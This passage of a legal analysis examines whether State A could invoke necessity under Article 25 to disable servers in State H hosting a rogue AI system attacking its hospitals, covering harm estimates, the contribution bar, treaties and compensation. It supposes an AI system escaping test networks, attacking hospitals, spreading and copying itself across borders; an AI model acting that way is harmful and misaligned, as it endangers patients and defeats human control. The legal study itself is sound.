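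This last objection is stronger against the comparison than against the ceiling. At hour 4, A would weigh its own patients against strangers in H, with no judge to check the result. A government in that position will tend to overestimate its own danger. Others can more easily check whether an emergency line stopped working than whether A weighed the two countries' interests fairly.

Sloane's objection also doesn't allow A to ignore H. He wants governments to discuss the trade-offs between competing interests openly, and to judge them by human dignity and welfare rather than by what states want for themselves. People in H who cannot reach an ambulance would matter a good deal under that approach.

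In any case, courts and governments no longer rely on the old incidents. Schaller reports that in most of the cases about Argentina's financial crisis, the arbitrators considered whether Argentina had seriously impaired the essential interests of the states to which it owed its obligations. Some governments have also accepted this condition in their statements on cyber operations, so A's adviser should plan for a court that applies it.

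The protection for "the international community as a whole" is less firmly established as custom. Sloane notes that Sarah Heathcote regards this phrase as the Commission's development of the law, although she thinks the rest of Article 25 records existing custom.

### Estimating the harm to other users

A cannot judge the harm from the number of servers. One server may connect emergency calls while a thousand others store old holiday photographs. A's agency should answer these questions before it acts, and keep the answers:

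1. Who depends on the servers? The list should include the customers who rent them and the people those customers serve, in H and elsewhere.
2. Which of these uses are essential? A should apply the same standard to H's interests as to its own. If A claims that a few hours without electricity would be grave, it can't dismiss a few hours without emergency calls.
3. How long would each service be lost? This may be longer than the operation, because programs that stop suddenly can need repairs before they work again.
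4. What backup exists? A needs to know whether H has tested it, how quickly it starts and how much of the normal load it can carry.
5. How sure is A of each answer? A should record the worst outcome it considers realistic as well as its best estimate.

Outsiders will struggle to answer the first question. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that data centres are so well secured that information about which services they host is seldom available. Almost three weeks after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, The Intercept (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the centres' users were military, civilian or both. In the worked case, if H's army also uses the building, cutting it off might affect national security, which is another essential interest. A should therefore ask the owner and H about the users, since they can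 identify the most important ones even if they keep the details secret.

The law of armed conflict helps somewhat with the second question, although it does not govern A's peacetime operation. Just Security reports a consensus that mere inconvenience does not count when a commander estimates harm to civilians. The commander must, however, count the loss of medical services if it damages people's health. A could sort the building's users in a similar way, but should not copy the rest of that law, which permits civilian deaths that are not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Article 25 does not let A seriously impair H's essential interests, however large the benefit.

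### Two data centre losses in 2026

The Gulf attacks show how quickly the loss of a data centre can affect ordinary life. On 1 March, according to Just Security, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. The strikes caused fires and power outages, and the firefighting did further damage. A strike soon afterwards damaged a third centre in Bahrain, perhaps because a drone hit something nearby. People in the Emirates could not use many banking and food delivery apps, and the sites there were still disrupted on 11 March.

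Jain (2026), in *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield*, adds that the outages disrupted aviation, logistics and the stock market. Millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi reportedly could not pay for taxis, order food or open their banking apps. These accounts show that people depended on the data centres, but not how many payments failed or whether anyone was physically harmed.

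Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* reports that a Russian attack on 23 September destroyed a data centre in Kyiv belonging to MiroHost, a Ukrainian web hosting company. Only about one customer in 20 was affected, because MiroHost had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to take over.

So the total destruction of a building can cause limited disruption if its users have somewhere else to go. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, makes a similar point, that data in the cloud can move fairly easily even though data centres cannot. The Kyiv figure comes from a company that had prepared for an attack during a war, so A should not assume that an emergency service in a peaceful country has done the same. The figure also counts all customers equally, but losing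 one customer in 20 would be a disaster if those lost included the ambulance service.

H largely determines how much harm a shutdown would do, because it decides in peacetime where to put its emergency line and whether to pay for a backup. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) makes a similar point about armed conflict, where peacetime decisions about the location and protection of data centres may determine the risks to civilians. One such decision, described in Just Security, is to host military systems only in data centres that do not support critical civilian data such as health or banking records.

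Article 25(1)(b) contains no exception for interests that their owner protected badly. If H put its emergency line in a commercial building without a backup, blaming H for the loss of the line would therefore be a poor argument for A. The same criticism could apply to A, which might have protected its own hospitals better. If H has no backup, A has to plan for that.

### Whether data centres and AI companies are essential interests

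Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024 and also plans to designate them as essential services. According to van Benthem's post on EJIL: Talk!, such designations impose domestic duties on operators to reduce risks and notify the authorities. She adds that treating AI systems and their infrastructure as critical may also affect how duties based on sovereignty apply. Jain reports that India already classifies data centres that host sensitive work as critical infrastructure.

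If H had made a similar designation, it would have better evidence that the building matters to the country, but it would still have to show which interest A's operation impaired and how seriously. Britain designated data centres as a class, although they differ greatly in what they do. If interference with any data centre automatically defeated the plea, no state could use the plea against an AI system running in one, however little anyone else depended on those machines. A court should consider the services that people lose and treat the designation as supporting evidence.

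H might also claim an essential interest in its AI industry. This claim is strongest for public services that depend on AI. Van Benthem notes that AI is beginning to underpin national security, the economy and healthcare. If doctors in H use a model hosted in the building to read urgent scans, H can point to the patients who would wait longer, without having to prove anything about the industry as a whole.

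H could also base a claim on its financial losses, because a state's economic well-being can be an essential interest. But the losses in the worked case are small for a country. If H's economy produces 300 billion euros a year, a loss of 60 million is 0.02% of annual output, and a loss of 3 million is 0.001%. Even in an economy a tenth of that size, the larger loss would be only 0.2%. H would have a much better case if it were a small country that earned much of its income from large data centres, and A disabled all of them for weeks.

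H may worry more about its reputation, since customers might leave a country where foreign agencies switch off servers. That worry is reasonable but hard to prove, and the dangerous system may already have frightened customers. A court should be even more sceptical if H claims an essential interest in keeping its AI companies ahead of foreign rivals. A could not rely on such an interest to justify disabling a competitor's servers, so H should not be able to rely on it to protect a system that is harming hospital patients. The answer might change if A's operation destroyed the only copy of a model that H's own public services used.

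### Effects on other states

Arimatsu and Schmitt point out that a hostile operation can have widespread consequences because digital infrastructure is so interconnected. A defensive operation can too. Schaller gives the example of a state that shuts down foreign infrastructure on which communications in a larger region depend. Mor and Kaushik write in an opinion article, *When data centres become targets of war*, that a disruption of the KA-SAT satellite network in 2022, at the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, cut communications for wind farms in Germany and emergency services in Poland.

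Necessity is more useful to A here than countermeasures. Schaller cites Schmitt and Pitts, who found that the plea allows a wider range of effects on third states. But A must still meet the plea's conditions for each state whose rights it breaches.

The legal position of State T is less clear if A has breached no obligation to T. Article 25(1)(b) protects the states "towards which the obligation exists", and A owes H the duty to respect H's territory. Suppose A cuts off the building and, as a result, shops in T cannot take cards. If T can show that A caused a loss of function on T's territory, T may have a claim for a breach of its sovereignty, and its essential interests would then count directly. If the law treats the loss as a remote economic effect, T has no claim, so A needs no defence against T. On the ceiling reading, T's losses might also be irrelevant to A's dispute with H unless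 they were widespread enough to harm the international community as a whole. On the comparison reading they would count, because the Commission referred to all other considerations.

The comparison gives the better result here. Without it, A could disregard a serious loss in T merely because the machine was across a border. In practice, A should include T in its estimate from the start, since it can't know at hour 4 how a court will classify the effects.

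T will probably find it hard to show serious impairment from a 12-hour payment outage if people can use cash or another processor. Its case would be stronger if nearly every pharmacy and food shop in T relied on the one processor. State I has a weaker claim than T. The data centre's owner is from I and may lose money, but one company's loss is unlikely to impair an essential interest of the country.

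### If A misjudges the effects

A may act carefully and still misjudge the harm. For example, its engineers may disable 400 servers that appear to run only the AI system, then discover that one of them also directed emergency calls. Article 25(1)(b) refers to what the act "does", which suggests that the test is the actual result. The Commission's phrase "reasonable assessment" suggests that the test is what A could have known when it acted. The law of armed conflict takes the second approach. Just Security explains that attackers must assess only the effects they could foresee.

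If the plea is judged by the operation's actual results, A bears the risk of every hidden connection in the building. This protects H, which did not choose the operation, but it would also make the lawfulness of the same careful decision depend on luck. A reckless government that cut off an emergency line would keep its plea if an unexpected backup worked, while a careful one could lose it because of a fault that nobody could have found.

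It is probably fairer to judge A by what it could reasonably have known, provided that A made a serious effort to find out. This fits how a court judges the peril. If A did not ask H about the emergency line, it could not call the outage unforeseeable. If H told A that the servers had no connection to emergency calls, H would have weak grounds to complain that A believed it. A court might still prefer the literal wording, so A cannot count on this protection.

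A's estimate also does not excuse harm that continues after A learns the estimate was wrong. If H reports ten minutes into the operation that emergency calls are failing, A is from then on knowingly impairing an essential interest and must restore the calls at once, even if the AI system starts running again.

### The two options in the worked case

To compare A's two options, suppose that the emergency line in H's data centre takes 100 calls an hour. Two in every hundred calls are about a life-threatening emergency, and a quarter of those patients would die if nobody answered. Suppose also that the attack on A's hospitals would kill one patient an hour from hour 6 until H's court order takes effect at hour 48. Either option would stop the attack completely while the servers were off. The 400 servers would stay off until hour 48.

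| Effect | Disabling the 400 servers | Cutting off the building for 12 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers affected | 400 | 10,000 |
| Losses to others | 3 million euros | 60 million euros |
| Emergency calls lost if H has no backup | 0 | 1,200 |
| Emergency calls lost if a backup starts after one hour | 0 | 100 |
| Emergency calls lost if a backup carries 95% from the start | 0 | 60 |
| Expected deaths in H without a backup | 0 | 6 |
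| Deaths prevented in A | 42 | 12 |
| Card payments in State T | Not affected | Interrupted for up to 12 hours |

If A's information is right, disabling the 400 servers passes the test on both readings, because the losses are modest, no essential service stops, and the operation protects hospital patients.

The readings give different results for cutting off the building without a backup. The cut would prevent 12 deaths in A and cause six in H, so a comparison that only counted lives would favour A. The ceiling would not allow it, because a half-day failure of H's emergency line, with 1,200 unanswered calls and six deaths, would seriously impair an essential interest. A court would probably not need to choose between the readings, because the expected deaths would make the cut a use of force, which the plea probably cannot cover, and A has a less harmful way to stop the system.

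A backup that starts after an hour reduces the expected deaths in H from six to one in every two such operations. That is still too great a risk to take without H's agreement. If H first moved all its emergency calls elsewhere, the cut would probably stay below the ceiling, but A would still have to explain why it needed to interrupt service for everyone else who uses the servers in the building.

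The zeros for the 400 servers assume that A's agency affects nothing else. Suppose there is a 5% chance that its software also disables the rest of the building for four hours. If that happened and H had no backup, H would lose 400 emergency calls and two people would probably die. The expected loss is therefore 20 calls and 0.1 deaths, much less than the 42 deaths A expects to prevent. A should still ask H to move its emergency calls before disabling anything. H also wants the system stopped, and moving the calls would remove most of the danger to its people.

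## When the acting state's own contribution or a treaty bars the plea

Even if State A's operation harms no essential interest of State H, Article 25(2) bars A from pleading necessity if A contributed to the situation or if the obligation it breached rules the plea out. These bars apply "in any case", however grave the danger. Contribution is the bigger problem for A, because a company in A built the AI system.

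### How large a contribution must be

Diamond (2021), in *The Impossibility of Noncontribution*, traces the contribution bar to the principle that nobody should benefit from their own wrong. Article 25 does not mention degrees of contribution. The International Law Commission's commentary adds that the contribution must be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral", but its only example is Hungary's part in the Danube dispute.

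The Commission made this bar stricter than the ones for force majeure and distress because it thought necessity needed narrower limits. A state loses the other two defences only if the emergency is "due" to its own conduct. A government that unwittingly helped to cause the problem while acting in good faith may still plead force majeure. In cases of distress, the Commission wanted to give priority to saving lives.

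The contribution must come from the state itself. A private developer's mistakes are not normally A's conduct, so A does not contribute merely because the developer is in A. But a state can contribute through inaction, so H's lawyers would probably focus on what A's officials knew about the company and what they failed to do about it.

### Whether contribution requires fault

Most of the decisions on this bar come from claims foreign investors brought after Argentina's economic crisis of about 2001. Diamond finds that the tribunals disagreed on whether a state must be at fault for the bar to apply. The table applies their readings, as he summarises them, to a hypothetical case in which A's regulator reviewed the AI system carefully and approved its release in the mistaken belief that it was safe.

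| Decision | Reading of contribution | Would the mistaken approval bar A's plea? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *LG&E* (2006) | The tribunal found no serious evidence of a contribution, and gave little explanation. | Only if H produced serious evidence |
| *Enron* (2007) | Misguided policies over a decade counted, but the tribunal did not define fault. | Unclear |
| *National Grid* (2008) | Policies that created "fertile ground" for the crisis counted, as did conduct that made it worse. | Possibly |
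| *Impregilo* (2011) | It was enough that the crisis followed from the state's conduct, if the contribution was substantial. | Probably |
| *Urbaser* (2016) | The state must have aimed its action at the matter that caused the emergency, or must have known that the emergency would result. | Probably not |

Only the *LG&E* and *Urbaser* tribunals found that Argentina had met this requirement. The tribunals that found against it did not all reason independently. Mondaq reports that the awards in *Enron* and *Sempra* contain several pages of nearly identical discussion of necessity.

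The committee that later annulled the *Enron* award described, but did not adopt, an even harsher, literal reading of Article 25. On that reading, any causal link, however small, would bar the plea, even if the state was blameless and could not have foreseen the result. Here too, the committee criticised the tribunal for relying on an economist's opinion without deciding whether fault meant deliberate, reckless or negligent conduct.

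*Impregilo*'s approach is closest to the text, since neither Article 25 nor the commentary mentions fault. But it would be harsh on a government that approves AI systems, because every approval is a cause of whatever the system does later. A court could avoid this by asking whether A's officials knew, or should have known, that their decision made this kind of emergency likely. H could show this more easily than knowledge that the emergency would happen, and the test would still protect a careful regulator.

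Tribunals have usually treated contribution as all or nothing, so A could lose its whole plea even if its mistakes explain only 40% of the danger. Diamond also finds that no tribunal has considered a time limit on the conduct that counts. H could cite a research grant that A gave the developer ten years ago, although a court should dismiss something so remote as incidental. A will probably have to prove this part of its plea, like the rest. The *LG&E* tribunal put the burden on the investors, but Diamond notes that this conflicts with the Commission's work.

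Under *National Grid*, A's behaviour during the emergency also matters. If A's agency tries a clumsy shutdown at hour 1 and the system responds by spreading to 20 more hospitals, H can argue that A helped create the danger it cites at hour 4.

### Five ways A might have contributed

A has the weakest case if one of its own laboratories lost control of the system. The laboratory's conduct is A's conduct, and the escape led directly to the emergency. A could still try to show that nobody could have foreseen the escape, but that would be difficult if its staff were testing the system's ability to hack. The same applies if a ministry hired a company to run the test and dictated the conditions. OpenAI had reduced some of its models' safeguards before the July incident. If a government had ordered that reduction, it would have trouble describing the escape as a private accident.

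State A would probably also lose the plea if it licensed the system's release despite specific warnings. Suppose the developer told the regulator that the system had broken out of its test network in 3 of 20 trials, and the regulator approved the release without conditions. The plea might then fail even under the *Urbaser* test. A general warning that advanced AI could be dangerous should not have the same effect, because the regulator could not learn from it what was wrong with this system.

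The case is harder if A had no AI safety law. Diamond argues that when a state breaches a duty meant to prevent an emergency, a court could treat the breach as initial evidence of contribution. His main example is the duty to prepare for pandemics. H could apply this argument to the duty to regulate AI that Druzin and colleagues propose, and argue that A contributed to the emergency by leaving its developers unregulated.

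This argument is not strong enough to bar the plea by itself. Druzin and colleagues are concerned with human extinction, and an attack on 30 hospitals is a much smaller danger. They also find that existing regulation does not address extinction risk, so if the duty they describe exists, few governments are likely to have fulfilled it. Even if A breached such a duty, the breach contributed to this emergency only if a law would have prevented it.

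H would do better to point to a particular safeguard that A rejected. In September 2024, for example, California's governor vetoed a bill on the safe development of the most advanced AI models. Records of such a decision could show what officials knew about the risks. A court would still have to ask whether the rejected law would have kept this system away from A's hospitals.

A's failure to patch its own networks should not bar the plea. Schaller reports that the Tallinn Manual 2.0 experts took this view of a state that merely fails to protect its cyber infrastructure adequately. H could reply that unpatched hospitals are "fertile ground" for an attack, in the words of *National Grid*. The experts' view is more sensible for computers, because almost every large network has some known flaw and the plea would otherwise rarely be available. But a court might take a different view of a ministry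 that had ordered hospitals to leave a dangerous flaw open, because that goes beyond a failure to protect.

If the developer broke A's law and hid this from the regulator, A has a good answer to the claim that it contributed to the situation. The answer is weaker if officials knew about the breach and ignored it. H could then also rely on the disputed duty of due diligence if the system first ran on servers in A and A could have stopped it there.

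### Whether the bar stops the states best able to act

A country with a large AI industry is likely to have the engineers for a remote operation, and it can order the developer to help. It is also more likely to have funded or licensed the system. A country with no AI industry would find it easier to show that it had not contributed to the danger, but it might be unable to stop the system.

Diamond describes a similar problem in pandemics. Governments need years to prepare for one, and they have so many duties along the way that a court can nearly always find a breach. He concludes that the requirement not to have contributed to the emergency is virtually impossible to satisfy and that lawyers should reconsider its role. This probably goes too far, since a court that finds a breach must still decide whether it contributed substantially to the emergency. The argument may also be weaker for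 AI, because a private company may build a system with little official involvement, while preparing for a pandemic is a government's own task.

Still, the bar could leave many people exposed. If A's laboratory released a system that threatened hospitals in ten countries, and only A could stop it, patients in the other nine would suffer unless A acted. Article 25 makes no exception for this case, even if A is trying to protect the international community as a whole.

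The best reply is that A can still act. Without the plea, its operation is wrongful and A is responsible for it, which seems fair if A's own recklessness put H in this position. A government might accept responsibility for a loss of 3 million euros. It might hesitate if its lawyers refused to approve an unlawful operation, or if it feared countermeasures from H.

H can remove most of this difficulty by consenting, because consent does not depend on who caused the danger. If the system also threatens State B, which did not contribute to the danger, B could rely on its own plea of necessity, and A could give B the developer's technical information. But if A directed and controlled B's operation, H could argue that A was using B to do what A could not lawfully do itself.

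The bar may also give governments a reason to avoid safety tests, since a bad result could later defeat their plea. Courts can weaken that incentive by also considering what officials should have known. A regulator that refused to read the developer's test results would then be no better off than one that read them and did nothing.

### Treaties that rule out necessity

The other bar applies if A breached a treaty that excludes necessity, either expressly or because its purpose shows that the parties meant it to apply in emergencies. If A and H had promised not to interfere with each other's data centres "in any circumstances, including an emergency", A could not plead necessity for breaking that promise. If they had promised only to "respect" each other's data centres, A probably could. A clause requiring 24 hours' notice before emergency action would be harder to interpret, because the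 parties had thought about emergencies and chosen a procedure that would take too long to save A's patients.

The exclusion covers only the treaty that contains it. A single operation can breach both that treaty and the general duty to respect H's sovereignty, so A might be able to plead necessity for the breach of sovereignty but not for the breach of the treaty.

Telecommunications treaties are unlikely to exclude the plea here. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, lets a member cut off private communications that appear dangerous to its security. A member may also suspend its international service if it immediately notifies the other members. H could argue that governments listed their emergency powers in this treaty and meant to have no others. But these powers concern a member's own services, not a dangerous system on foreign servers.

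Humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict rather than A's peacetime operation, is much stricter. Some of its treaties expressly exclude military necessity, and others implicitly exclude the plea because they were written for wartime emergencies. A government could not use Article 25 to excuse bombing a hospital that housed the dangerous servers.

Human rights treaties often have their own emergency clauses. As Diamond explains, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state depart from certain rights in a public emergency. The measures must be necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory, and the state must notify the United Nations. If A could plead necessity instead, these conditions would lose much of their value. The International Court of Justice raised this problem in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall but did not resolve it. It is safer to assume that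 the treaty's own clause applies.

This matters most for what A does at home, such as ordering telephone companies to disconnect customers. It is less clear that A owes people in H duties under the Covenant during a remote operation, because the Covenant protects people who are subject to a state's jurisdiction. If the Covenant did apply and A's operation caused deaths in H, A could not rely on the emergency clause, which does not allow a state to depart from the right to life.

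No AI agreement discussed by Druzin and colleagues appears to exclude the plea. They describe the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2024, as the first legally binding treaty on AI risks. Its principles are very general, so it is hard to infer that its drafters meant to rule out a defence they did not mention. The convention binds a state only once it is in force and the state has joined, so A's adviser should check whether it applies between A and H. The European Union's AI Act is legislation for EU members, so it would not settle a dispute between A and H unless both were members.

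### Both bars in the worked case

The facts do not show that A contributed to the situation of necessity. A company in A built the system, but a court could not infer from this that A funded it, approved it or knew of a defect. At hour 0, A's adviser should ask the regulator for its file on the company, because the plea may not be worth preparing if the file shows that A contributed.

Suppose the file shows that the regulator asked for 20 escape tests and the company reported that the system had not escaped in any of them, but the company had concealed three escapes. A should be able to plead necessity, provided that the regulator had no reason to doubt the report. If the company had disclosed the three escapes and the regulator had still approved the release without conditions, the plea would probably fail, and A would need H's consent much more urgently.

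An obligation that excludes necessity is less likely to bar A's plea if A's agency disables only the 400 servers. The duty to respect H's sovereignty does not itself rule out necessity, and nothing in the facts suggests that A and H have a treaty that does. If A cuts off the whole building, it must also check its treaties with State T, since one might protect cross-border payments even in an emergency.

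## Ending the operation, restoring service and paying compensation

Suppose State A's agency shuts down the 400 servers by hour 6 and a court later accepts the plea of necessity. The ruling does not settle how long the agency may stay in the building it entered in State H, or who compensates the other people who lost 3 million euros.

### When the duty to respect H's sovereignty returns

Under Article 27 of the Articles on State Responsibility, A must again comply with its obligation "if and to the extent that" the necessity no longer exists. The International Law Commission added the words "to the extent" to cover emergencies that fade gradually and allow a state to comply in part. If A's analysts find at hour 20 that 150 of the 400 servers only stored old files and cannot run the AI system, A must release those 150 immediately. It may keep the other 250 disabled until H can take over.

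H should be able to take over at hour 48, but its court might refuse the order. A refusal would not automatically extend A's plea, and A would have to reassess the danger and the alternatives. If the hospitals had repaired their defences by then, A would have to withdraw even though the system might start running again. If patients were still in danger, A could argue that the necessity continued, but a judge would want to know why H's court had disagreed.

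### Handing back the servers

Article 27 contains no instructions for leaving a computer. The following steps would restore H's control and preserve the evidence both governments will need:

1. Agree on a time. H's engineers should isolate the 400 servers from the network before A's agency lets go of them, so that the system cannot run in between.
2. Transfer control. A should give H working passwords, the key to any files it encrypted and a list of every setting it changed. H should then change the passwords.
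3. Delete implants. A should remove the software it placed on the servers and on any machine it passed through to reach them. It should give H a list so that H's engineers can check.
4. Share the forensic data. H needs the logs and A's record of its commands. A needs its own copy to defend the plea. If both sides record a digital fingerprint of the files on the same day, either can show later that nobody has altered them.
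5. Return other people's data. A should delete its copies of customers' files unless H agrees that A may keep some as evidence.

Any implant that A left behind after the emergency would breach H's sovereignty, and necessity would no longer excuse it. A's agency may want to keep secret the software flaw it used to get in, so that it can use the flaw again. Article 27 does not clearly require A to disclose it. But the data centre's owner cannot fix a flaw it does not know about, and H would have good reason to suspect that A meant to break in again.

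Restoring service is harder if it would restart the attack on A's hospitals. A must return control of the machines to H, but it need not leave the AI system running. H's engineers can start the servers without a network connection and keep the model's files encrypted. If the same customer also kept ordinary business records on the servers, the engineers can move those to clean machines. If they cannot safely separate the records from the system, H's authorities should decide whether the servers stay off, since by then H can contain the system on its own.

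### Whether A must pay after a successful plea

Article 27 also leaves open "the question of compensation for any material loss". The Commission explained that without such compensation, a state could shift the cost of defending its own interests onto an innocent state. It called compensation a proper condition for relying on a defence "in certain cases", but did not say which. The six defences cover very different situations. For example, a state that launches an armed attack can hardly expect payment from a victim that lawfully defends itself. The Commission therefore left the acting state to agree with the affected states on whether to pay and how much.

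H has a strong claim to compensation on grounds of fairness, because it did nothing wrong and A received the benefit. Having to pay also gives A a reason to be careful. If A never had to pay, an operation that cost others 60 million euros would cost A no more than one that cost them 3 million.

The early precedents are mixed. In the *Company General of the Orinoco* case of 1905, a French company complained that Venezuela had cancelled part of its concession. The umpire accepted that Venezuela's duty to preserve itself came before the contract, but held that Venezuela owed the company compensation in place of the contract. H could cite this decision, although it concerned a company's contract and relied on the old doctrine of self-preservation. A could answer that Britain paid the owner of the *Torrey Canyon* nothing after bombing the wreck. That precedent is weak against H, because the ship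 was the source of the danger, while most of the people who would lose money in H had no connection with the AI system.

A should pay for the material loss it causes, although the law does not clearly oblige it to. The defence is valuable to A even if it has to pay, because a successful plea spares A a finding of wrongdoing and deprives H of any ground for countermeasures. The stronger objection to requiring payment is that a poor country might hesitate to protect its patients if it could not afford the compensation. That is a reason to let it pay in instalments or to find others who will contribute, but not to leave the loss with strangers in H.

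The case for sharing the cost is strongest when an operation protects many countries. Suppose the system was also attacking hospitals in nine other states and A's operation stopped all the attacks. If A alone paid, the other nine would be protected for free, and next time each government would have a reason to wait for another to act. If the ten states split 3 million euros equally, each would pay 300,000. Shares based on the number of hospitals protected would be fairer, but the governments could argue about them for years.

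Article 27 does not require the other nine to contribute, and the Commission discussed payment only by the state that relies on the defence. A should pay H first and then try to collect from the others, because H should not have to pursue ten governments for a loss that one of them caused.

### What A owes if the plea fails

If the plea fails, A has committed a wrongful act and must end the operation if it is still going on. It may also have to give assurances that it will not do the same again. Article 31 requires A to make full reparation, which the Permanent Court of International Justice said in the *Factory at Chorzów* case must, as far as possible, wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act. Articles 34 to 37 provide for reparation through restitution, compensation and satisfaction.

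Restitution means restoring the situation that existed before the act. Taken literally, this would include restoring an AI system that was attacking 30 hospitals. A has good grounds to answer that Article 35 does not require restitution if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of receiving it instead of compensation, and that H may usually choose compensation anyway. If A has erased files that nobody can recover, restitution is impossible and A has to pay for them. Political embarrassment or an obstacle in A's own law does not make restitution impossible.

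Compensation covers damage that can be valued in money, including lost profits if H proves them. It covers losses to H and to its people and companies, but it does not punish A. H cannot recover losses that are too remote or that it could reasonably have avoided. If H could have restarted most of the building's services at hour 18 but left them off for a month, A would not have to pay for the month.

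A second cause of the damage does not usually reduce the compensation a state owes. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice awarded Britain the full amount of its claim against Albania for ships damaged by mines, although Albania had not laid the mines and had only failed to warn of them. If A's operation and an old fault in the telephone network together stopped H's emergency calls, A could owe compensation for the whole loss. The Commission recognised an exception where the injured state was also at fault, which A might invoke if H had ignored repeated warnings about its backup.

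These rules leave a good deal to negotiation. According to a United Nations document on compensation, Article 36 states a general principle rather than detailed criteria, and the Commission has been criticised for not going far enough. In a statement on compensation, Oyarzabal (2026) was still discussing where lawyers should address certain questions, including claims made after another state has asked only for the wrongful act to stop. That could matter if H demanded only A's withdrawal and State T later asked for money.

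Satisfaction addresses the affront to H as a state, which cannot be valued in money. It may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. A court can also provide it by declaring that A acted unlawfully. After the explosions in the Corfu Channel, the British navy swept the mines from Albanian waters without permission, and the International Court of Justice declared that the operation had violated Albania's sovereignty. This precedent is unfavourable to A because the mines were also a real danger.

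Payments can also help repair relations. In the *Rainbow Warrior* case, the arbitrators awarded New Zealand no compensation but recommended that France pay 2 million dollars into a fund to promote friendly relations. A could make a similar gesture by funding a backup for H's emergency line.

### The bill in the worked case

The table breaks down the losses from each operation by head of loss, in millions of euros. The breakdown is invented, but the totals come from the worked case.

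| Head of loss | Who suffers it | 400 servers | Whole building for 12 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairs and data recovery | The data centre's owner, from State I | 1.2 | 6 |
| Lost rent | The same owner | 0.8 | 4 |
| Lost profits | Businesses in H | 0.6 | 30 |
| Failed card payments | Businesses in State T | 0 | 15 |
| Emergency work | H's authorities | 0.4 | 5 |
| Total | | 3 | 60 |

The Commission described "material loss" in Article 27 as narrower than the concept of damage elsewhere in the Articles, but did not say whether it includes lost income. If it does not, A would owe only the cost of repairs and emergency work.

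| Outcome | 400 servers | Whole building |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plea succeeds and A has no duty to pay | 0 | 0 |
| The plea succeeds and A pays for repairs and emergency work | 1.6 | 11 |
| The plea succeeds and A pays for every loss in the first table | 3 | 60 |
| The plea fails and the claimants prove every loss | 3 | 66 |

The plea could succeed for the whole building only if H had moved its emergency calls elsewhere first. The last row assumes that H had no backup, that six people died, and that compensation is 1 million euros per death. Awards for deaths vary widely. Iraq paid the United States 27 million dollars for the 37 people killed when its aircraft hit the USS *Stark* in 1987, or about 730,000 dollars per death. Arbitrators have traditionally added up the value of the money and care the dead person would have given the family and an amount for the family's suffering.

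If A disables only the 400 servers, it could therefore owe 3 million euros whether it wins or loses. If it loses, it would also have to apologise and perhaps pay some interest, but the main financial risk is choosing the wrong operation.

H might not be able to collect the whole amount itself, because 2 million of the 3 million is for losses suffered by the owner, a company from State I. State I could seek compensation for the company, but after a failed plea it would have to show that A had breached an obligation to State I and not just to H. The owner might also have its own claim under an investment treaty. T would have a similar problem with its 15 million, and A would argue that those losses were too remote. If T's claim failed, the bill for cutting off the building would fall from 66 million to 51 million.

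Compensation may also exclude some smaller items. In the *Saiga* case, the tribunal awarded Saint Vincent and the Grenadines about 2.1 million dollars, but nothing for the time its officials had spent on the dispute, because this was part of their normal work. H should therefore keep separate records of what it spent on outside engineers and on moving its emergency calls. H would have no claim for the AI model's value to its developer, a company in A.

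### Who reviews the claim

The first review of A's plea will probably be an exchange of letters. H should protest promptly, describe what A did and reserve its right to compensation, since A might later treat a long silence as acceptance. A should answer with evidence, even if no court will hear the case. Outsiders can then assess A's claim of peril, though Lahmann, drawing on Crawford, would allow A some margin of appreciation.

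Most disputes of this size should end in a settlement. In January 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite crashed in Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed the cost of finding and removing the debris, and in 1981 the two governments agreed on 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of Canada's claim. The payment was ex gratia, meaning the Soviet Union did not admit a legal duty to make it. A could offer H the full 3 million euros on the same terms, and H's companies would have their money years before a judgment.

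H could also complain to the UN Security Council, which can discuss the dispute and demand that A end its operation. But the Council is a political body, and if A is a permanent member, it can veto measures against itself. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council affirmed Iraq's liability for the losses, and a UN commission assessed claims. The Council seems very unlikely to do the same for 400 servers, though it might take an interest if several powerful states began disabling one another's data centres.

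A court can decide the case only if both A and H accept its jurisdiction, as Hungary and Slovakia did. Some states have declared in advance that they accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Once the Court has jurisdiction over a breach, it can also decide on the remedy, as it held in *LaGrand* (Germany v. United States).

If a special agreement between A and H asked the judges only about "reparation for a breach" and the plea succeeded, there would be no wrongful act to repair, and A could argue that the judges had no power to award anything. H should therefore insist on a separate question about compensation under Article 27. A may accept this if it is confident of its plea and wants a ruling that it acted lawfully.

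### Whether the 1969 convention could serve as a model

The 1969 convention that followed the *Torrey Canyon* disaster allows a coastal state to act against a foreign ship on the high seas when an accident threatens its coast with grave and imminent pollution. Schaller explains that the convention requires the state to consult, give notice, and assess whether its measures are necessary and proportionate, taking into account the damage they may cause. It also provides for compensation and dispute settlement.

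The convention's proportionality test would suit AI emergencies well. Article V requires the coastal state to consider how probable the damage is, how likely its measures are to work and what harm they may cause. State A has to answer the same questions about the 400 servers. The duty to consult would also work if governments kept a hotline open, and the convention lets a state act without prior consultation when the situation is extremely urgent.

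The rule on payment is less suitable. Under Article VI, a state owes compensation for damage caused by measures that go beyond what is reasonably necessary. If A applied this rule and disabled only the 400 servers, it might owe nothing. That may be fair to the owner of a wrecked tanker leaking oil, but it would be unfair to a business in H that merely used the same building as the AI system.

A larger difficulty is that the convention applies on the high seas, where no state is sovereign, while a data centre stands on some state's territory. Governments that allowed one another to bomb a sinking tanker will be much more reluctant to allow foreign agencies into computers that handle their citizens' records. An AI system, unlike oil, could also copy itself to other countries while the governments are consulting.

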